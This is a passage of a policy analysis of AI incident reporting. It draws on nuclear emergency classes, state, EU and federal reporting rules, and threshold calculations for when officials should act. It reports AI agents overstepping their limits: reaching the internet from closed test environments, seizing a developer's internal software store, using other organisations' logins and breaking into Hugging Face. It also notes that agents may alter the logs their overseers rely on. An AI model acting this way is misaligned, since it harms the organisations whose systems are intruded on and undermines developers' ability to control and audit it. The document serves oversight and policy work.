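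When pressure in the containment building rises past a listed value, a nuclear operator knows which emergency class to declare. Engineers spent years working out those values. The NRC did not judge classification mature enough for a 15-minute goal until 1995, 16 years after Three Mile Island. Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, the AI field had no consensus even on what an "incident" was.

Developers do have technical events that they could put into a similar scheme. The levels below are an illustration and no regulator has adopted them:

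| Class | Nuclear example | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | Confirmed security threat | An agent reaches the internet from a closed test environment |
| Alert | Attack on land the company controls | An agent takes administrator control of one of the developer's internal systems |
| Site area emergency | Attack inside the protected area | An agent uses login details that belong to another organisation |
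| General emergency | Possible release of radiation beyond the site | The developer cannot stop the agent, or stolen model weights are in unknown hands |

On this scale, the forbidden internet access that OpenAI's staff saw in May 2026 would have been an "unusual event". The takeover of the internal software store in July would have been an "alert" if staff had recognised their own agents as the cause. OpenAI would still have had to report the takeover after repairing the store, because the nuclear rule forbids using the decision time as a grace period. The scheme would not have required a report on 11 July, when the agents entered Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not yet know of the attack.

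The lowest class would also let companies report doubtful events. The state AI acts have only one class, the critical safety incident, so a cautious lawyer has every reason to say that a doubtful event falls outside it. A company that can declare an unusual event without admitting to a catastrophe has less to lose. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry body whose guidance many plants follow, says that such a classification scheme also helps outside authorities decide in time what to do for the public.

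Some nuclear arrangements would be much harder to transfer to AI. A plant does not move, so the company knows in advance which county officials to call and which households are within about ten miles. An AI agent can enter a hospital's systems in one country and a bank's in another on the same afternoon, and the developer may not know whose systems they are. A pressure gauge can fail, but the reactor cannot alter its readings, whereas an agent may alter the records its developer relies on. Action levels for AI would therefore have to use logs that the agent cannot change. AI systems also change every few months, so a list of levels that a company reviews once a year, as a nuclear plant does, would soon be out of date.

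For these reasons, a first AI rule would probably have to allow hours rather than the minutes allowed by the nuclear rule. It could give a developer perhaps four hours from the first logged indication to decide whether the event is on the list, and another hour to report it. As in the fire-alarm example, it could also require a report if staff still cannot tell after four hours. These numbers are guesses, and regulators would need to test them in drills and, given the NRC's experience, in real events before relying on them.

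Regulators would also have to prepare. Before a new nuclear plant can run above 5% power, the company must have a working system for alerting the people nearby and show that the authorities can decide promptly what to do when it calls. No AI law requires anyone to show that the office receiving a developer's report could decide promptly how to respond.

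## What an authority could do with an early, incomplete report

Suppose the developer in the weekend example reports on Monday afternoon, a few hours after it detects the intrusion. Its engineers have stopped the agent, and they know that it used another company's login details at 9:00 on Saturday. They don't know how it got in, what it copied or whether it left anything running. An official who read this on Monday could still:

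- call the company whose systems the agent entered and ask it to change its passwords;
- ask that company and its hosting provider to keep their logs;
- ask the developer whether it has cancelled every login the agent held;
- ask other developers whether their own agents have done anything similar;
- alert an agency that can warn other users of the same software once someone finds the flaw.

An official can ask for all of this without any special power. The question about logins matters because switching off the agent may not end the intrusion. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants discussed how isolating one computer may not stop an agent that can reach many tools and connected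 services.

But if a developer refuses to answer, the official needs the power to compel a response. Few of the offices that receive AI reports can do so quickly.

### What each recipient must do

| Recipient | Duty on receiving a report | Deadline | Emergency power |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | Review it; may pass it on | None; annual summary from 1 January 2027 | None in the reporting section |
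| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | Review it; may share it with other government bodies | None; annual report from 1 January 2028 | None apparent; can make rules |
| Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Review it | None; annual summary from 2029 | None apparent in the reporting rules |
| EU AI Office, for general-purpose models | No fixed step | None | No emergency procedure, but can demand information, test a model, require corrections and restrict its availability in the EU |
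| National market surveillance authority, under Article 73 | Take appropriate measures; notify the Commission | 7 days for measures; immediately for the notice | Product-safety measures |

The California section that Counsel Stack reproduces does not let the Office of Emergency Services order a developer to stop a test or preserve evidence. It also does not list the victim, other companies or foreign governments among those with whom the office may share a report. An official could probably warn them in general terms without handing over the report, but a cautious official would want legal advice first.

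The office runs the California State Warning Center, which is staffed at all hours and takes calls about emergencies such as chemical spills. The AI act doesn't require developers to report there, or require the centre's staff to read their reports. The Governor can also proclaim a state of emergency under separate legislation, but officials would first have to persuade the Governor that a four-field form reporting a computer intrusion justified it.

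California's annual summaries come too late to serve as warnings. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its schedule of agency reports, lists the first summary as due on 1 January 2027. An incident that the office reviews on 2 January 2027 may not appear in a summary until January 2028. The first summary could be almost empty, since officials judged that even the Hugging Face break-in fell below the reporting threshold.

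New York's office will have closer formal ties to the companies it oversees. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that large frontier developers must pay towards running the programme and file a disclosure statement every two years. The statement names three points of contact, so an official with an unclear report would know whom to call, though perhaps not outside working hours. The office could use its rulemaking power to ask for an emergency contact. It can fine a developer $1,000 a day for operating without a current statement, but the state Attorney General has to seek the penalty for a late incident report.

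Illinois sends each report to its emergency agency and its Attorney General. That gives a report two chances of being read carefully, but each office could also assume that the other is dealing with it.

Only the EU's national authorities have a fixed deadline for action. A provider may take up to two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and the authority then has seven days to act, so measures could come as late as nine days after the provider became aware. The total is 17 days for a death and 22 days in other cases. Measures such as taking a product off the market would suit a faulty diagnostic system that many hospitals use, because removing it would protect later patients, but they would do little about an agent already inside someone's network.

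The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 would make incomplete reports more useful. According to Freshfields, a provider that can't tell within two days whether a disruption is irreversible should send an initial report anyway. The provider should then answer the authority's questions within 24 hours, so officials could fill gaps in the report the next day. But the guidance was still a draft in October 2026, and providers probably won't have to file these reports until December 2027.

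The AI Office has the widest powers. According to Mondaq, it can require documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, test the model itself if the answers are inadequate, and then demand corrections or, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. A provider that ignores a request for information or gives false answers can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But each step takes time, and restricting availability may not contain the danger, since it would not have stopped agents running in OpenAI's own tests.

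### The Commission's follow-up to the summer break-ins

On 31 July 2026, European Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each briefed them privately about the summer break-ins before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express. The briefings can't have come long before publication, because OpenAI published a day after it linked its agents to the attack, and Anthropic published within a week of finding its break-ins. One official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more formally.

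The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq describes one set of requests on security, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on the market. It also describes a second set, on transparency and copyright, sent to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients at the time.

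In October, several outlets reported that the EU had requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic. finanzen.at's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report from the German news agency dpa, says that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital policy commissioner, named the two companies in an interview published on 9 October. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, which repeats Euronews' reporting, says the Commission had found that the companies did not volunteer enough information.

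These were most likely the August requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that they covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, which matches the August list. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* instead presents them as following advice from a scientific panel that met on 9 October. But when Virkkunen described the sequence to Portuguese journalists in November, she mentioned no requests between those in August and the new questions the Commission sent on 6 November.

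The November questions are the first known to be specifically about the incidents. The Commission asked how many there had been, what kinds had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. Commission officials had confirmed the briefings 14 weeks earlier. Virkkunen said that the companies had sent incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

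On 9 November, the Commission had received the replies to its August requests for information and was still analysing them. It has not announced any breach or penalty, and does not appear to have made any later step public. Virkkunen described such requests as the usual first step and investigations as a possible later one, though press accounts often call this matter an investigation.

The 14 weeks don't show how quickly the AI Office would react in an emergency. Nobody knew of an attack still in progress on 31 July, and the office had held its powers for less than four weeks when it sent the first requests. Waiting until November to ask how many incidents there had been is harder to defend, because a phone call in August could have produced a provisional answer.

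The office also faces a legal objection. The AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx reports that specialists therefore doubt that the Act covers the break-ins. In remarks quoted by Punto Informatico, a Commission official replied that the Act starts to apply if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. A company that disagreed could contest an urgent demand while its agent was still active. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code of Practice, so they have at least promised to report serious incidents.

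### The federal voluntary practices

In the United States, much of the government's technical expertise is outside the state reporting systems. On 16 October 2026, days after the White House demanded immediate disclosure, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents that arise while companies train and test AI agents.

The practices focus on control incidents, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. Those controls may be explicit or implicit, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The practices also define a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one".

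A control incident is one that the AI system itself causes, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target. One event can be both, as the Hugging Face break-in was, but a control incident doesn't have to involve hacking. The agencies' examples include an agent that operates physical machinery in unauthorised ways, contacts outsiders or makes payments without permission.

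Both definitions cover much more than the states' definition of a critical safety incident. The weekend intrusion counts as a control incident as soon as the agent goes beyond its task to use another company's logins. If engineers found that a test environment was accidentally connected to the internet and closed the connection before any agent used it, that could count as a near miss.

Under the definition, actions directed by an outsider don't count as uninstructed. On Monday afternoon, the developer in the weekend example may not know whether an outsider was directing its agent, and so may not know which federal recipient to choose. If it waits to find out, it loses the benefit of reporting early.

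In their voluntary incident practices, NIST, the NSA and CISA ask a developer to notify everyone whose systems its agent compromised, including those it only passed through on the way to its target. The developer should also meet its legal duties, which may include reports to CISA and the police. The agencies then invite it to share details of control incidents and near misses with NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. They want these reports to explain what the agent did without permission and why, as well as which systems it compromised. They also ask companies to share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

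This order could mean that the specialists at CAISSI hear last, after a developer's lawyers have finished several state filings. In the weekend example, the developer probably has no legal duty to fulfil first, so it could write to CAISSI on Monday, but it isn't required to write at all.

None of the three agencies can order a private developer to stop a test. NIST sets standards and does not regulate companies. CISA can publish public warnings and order civilian federal agencies to protect their systems. If the agent got in through a flaw in a widely used file-transfer program, CISA would be the most useful recipient, but the voluntary AI reports go to the other two agencies. Because the three agencies wrote the practices together, the other two may well pass the reports on, but a developer would be safer sending CISA a copy directly.

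Under the practices, developers should notify victims, but there is little help for a victim that notices an attack first and doesn't know whose agent is responsible. An executive at the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices address companies that train and test agents and neglect the organisations that agents attack. That criticism is partly unfair, given the advice to notify victims.

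MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST will examine what AI incident reports need to contain, and that participants in the May workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. They also recommended common report formats, according to ExecutiveGov. With these, an official could compare the same fields in two developers' reports and notice sooner that both developers' agents had used the same flaw.

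### When a doubtful report justifies acting

An official with a thin report has to decide whether to act before knowing if the danger is real. Acting here means an activation, in which the authority calls in staff, contacts other agencies and warns possible victims. It is worthwhile when

p × L > C

where *p* is the probability that the report describes a real emergency, *L* is the loss that acting now would avoid, and *C* is the cost of a needless activation. The lowest probability that justifies acting is therefore *C* divided by *L*. If a needless activation costs $1 million and acting now would avoid a loss of $200 million, the threshold is 0.5%.

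These figures are invented, but they show that weak evidence can be enough to justify activation when the stakes are high. The rule would also produce many false alarms. At a probability of exactly 0.5%, officials would activate 200 times on average, at a total cost of $200 million, to avoid one $200 million loss. The other 199 activations would be needless, and few agencies would keep their budget or credibility after that many false alarms.

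An official can't tell from the 2026 record whether a typical report passes this threshold. TechRadar counts roughly 30 disclosed accounts of unauthorised actions by agents at four developers between July and October, and says that about half of the incidents reached an outside party. None is known to have caused a loss near $200 million. A statistical rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the true rate at 3/*n*, with 95% confidence, after *n* cases without a disaster. For 30 cases that is 10%, or 20 times the threshold. Lowering the limit to 0.5% would take about 600 cases without a disaster, and even then the next generation of models might behave differently.

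A phone call can resolve many doubtful reports. Suppose a report has a 0.3% chance of describing a real emergency, which is too low to justify activation. The official calls the developer and asks whether its agent used another organisation's login details. If the answer would be yes in 90% of real emergencies and 5% of false alarms, a yes raises the probability to about 5%, ten times the activation threshold, and a no lowers it to about 0.03%. The official would activate after about one such call in 19 and still catch 90% of real emergencies. Nobody has measured these percentages for AI incidents, but officials could begin to estimate them by recording what developers told them and how each case ended.

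Officials can also start with a cheap step that they can undo. The European Commission did this when it came under a cyberattack that it attributed to the misuse of an AI tool. It detected the incident on 22 October 2026 and confirmed it four days later. As a precaution, it took several applications offline and has since restored most of them, according to Yeni Şafak's *EU Commission confirms AI-generated cyber campaign, no staff-wide breach found*. The Commission hasn't said whether it took them offline before confirming the attack. A precaution that cost $50,000 and prevented the same $200 million loss would be worthwhile if the loss had more than a 0.025% chance of happening.

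### False alarms, weak powers and late reports

False alarms waste staff time, and people who have received several may ignore the next warning. Suppose each false alarm leads 2% of organisations to ignore the next real warning. If that warning could have avoided a $200 million loss, the expected loss from ignoring it is $4 million, which brings the full cost of each false alarm to $5 million.

Acting prevents less loss when an authority has weak powers. If it can only ask developers and victims for help, and what they do prevents just a tenth of the loss, the avoidable loss falls to $20 million.

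| Situation | Cost of a needless activation | Loss avoided by acting | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $1 million | $200 million | 0.5% |
| False alarms reduce trust | $5 million | $200 million | 2.5% |
| Authority can prevent only a tenth of the loss | $1 million | $20 million | 5% |
| Both problems | $1.4 million | $20 million | 7% |
| Authority can only file the report | $1 million | None | Never worthwhile |

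With both problems, the damage to trust is only $400,000, because a warning from a weak authority was worth less to begin with. The threshold still rises to 14 times its original level. An official in that position is right to wait for better evidence, but the incident continues in the meantime. If the same official could order a developer to pause its agents, they could act on a much less certain report.

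The avoidable loss also shrinks as an attack goes on. Assume that it starts at $200 million and halves every day. In the weekend example, the developer detects the intrusion two days after onset, and the latest reports under different deadlines counted from detection would give these results, with the original $1 million cost:

| Deadline from detection | Time since onset | Loss still avoidable | Threshold |
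|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 2 days | $50 million | 2% |
| 24 hours | 3 days | $25 million | 4% |
| 72 hours | 5 days | $6.25 million | 16% |
| 15 days | 17 days | About $1,500 | Never worthwhile |

The result depends heavily on how fast the avoidable loss declines. If it halved every 30 days instead, about $135 million would still be avoidable at the time of a day 17 report, and the threshold would be about 0.7%, barely higher than at onset.
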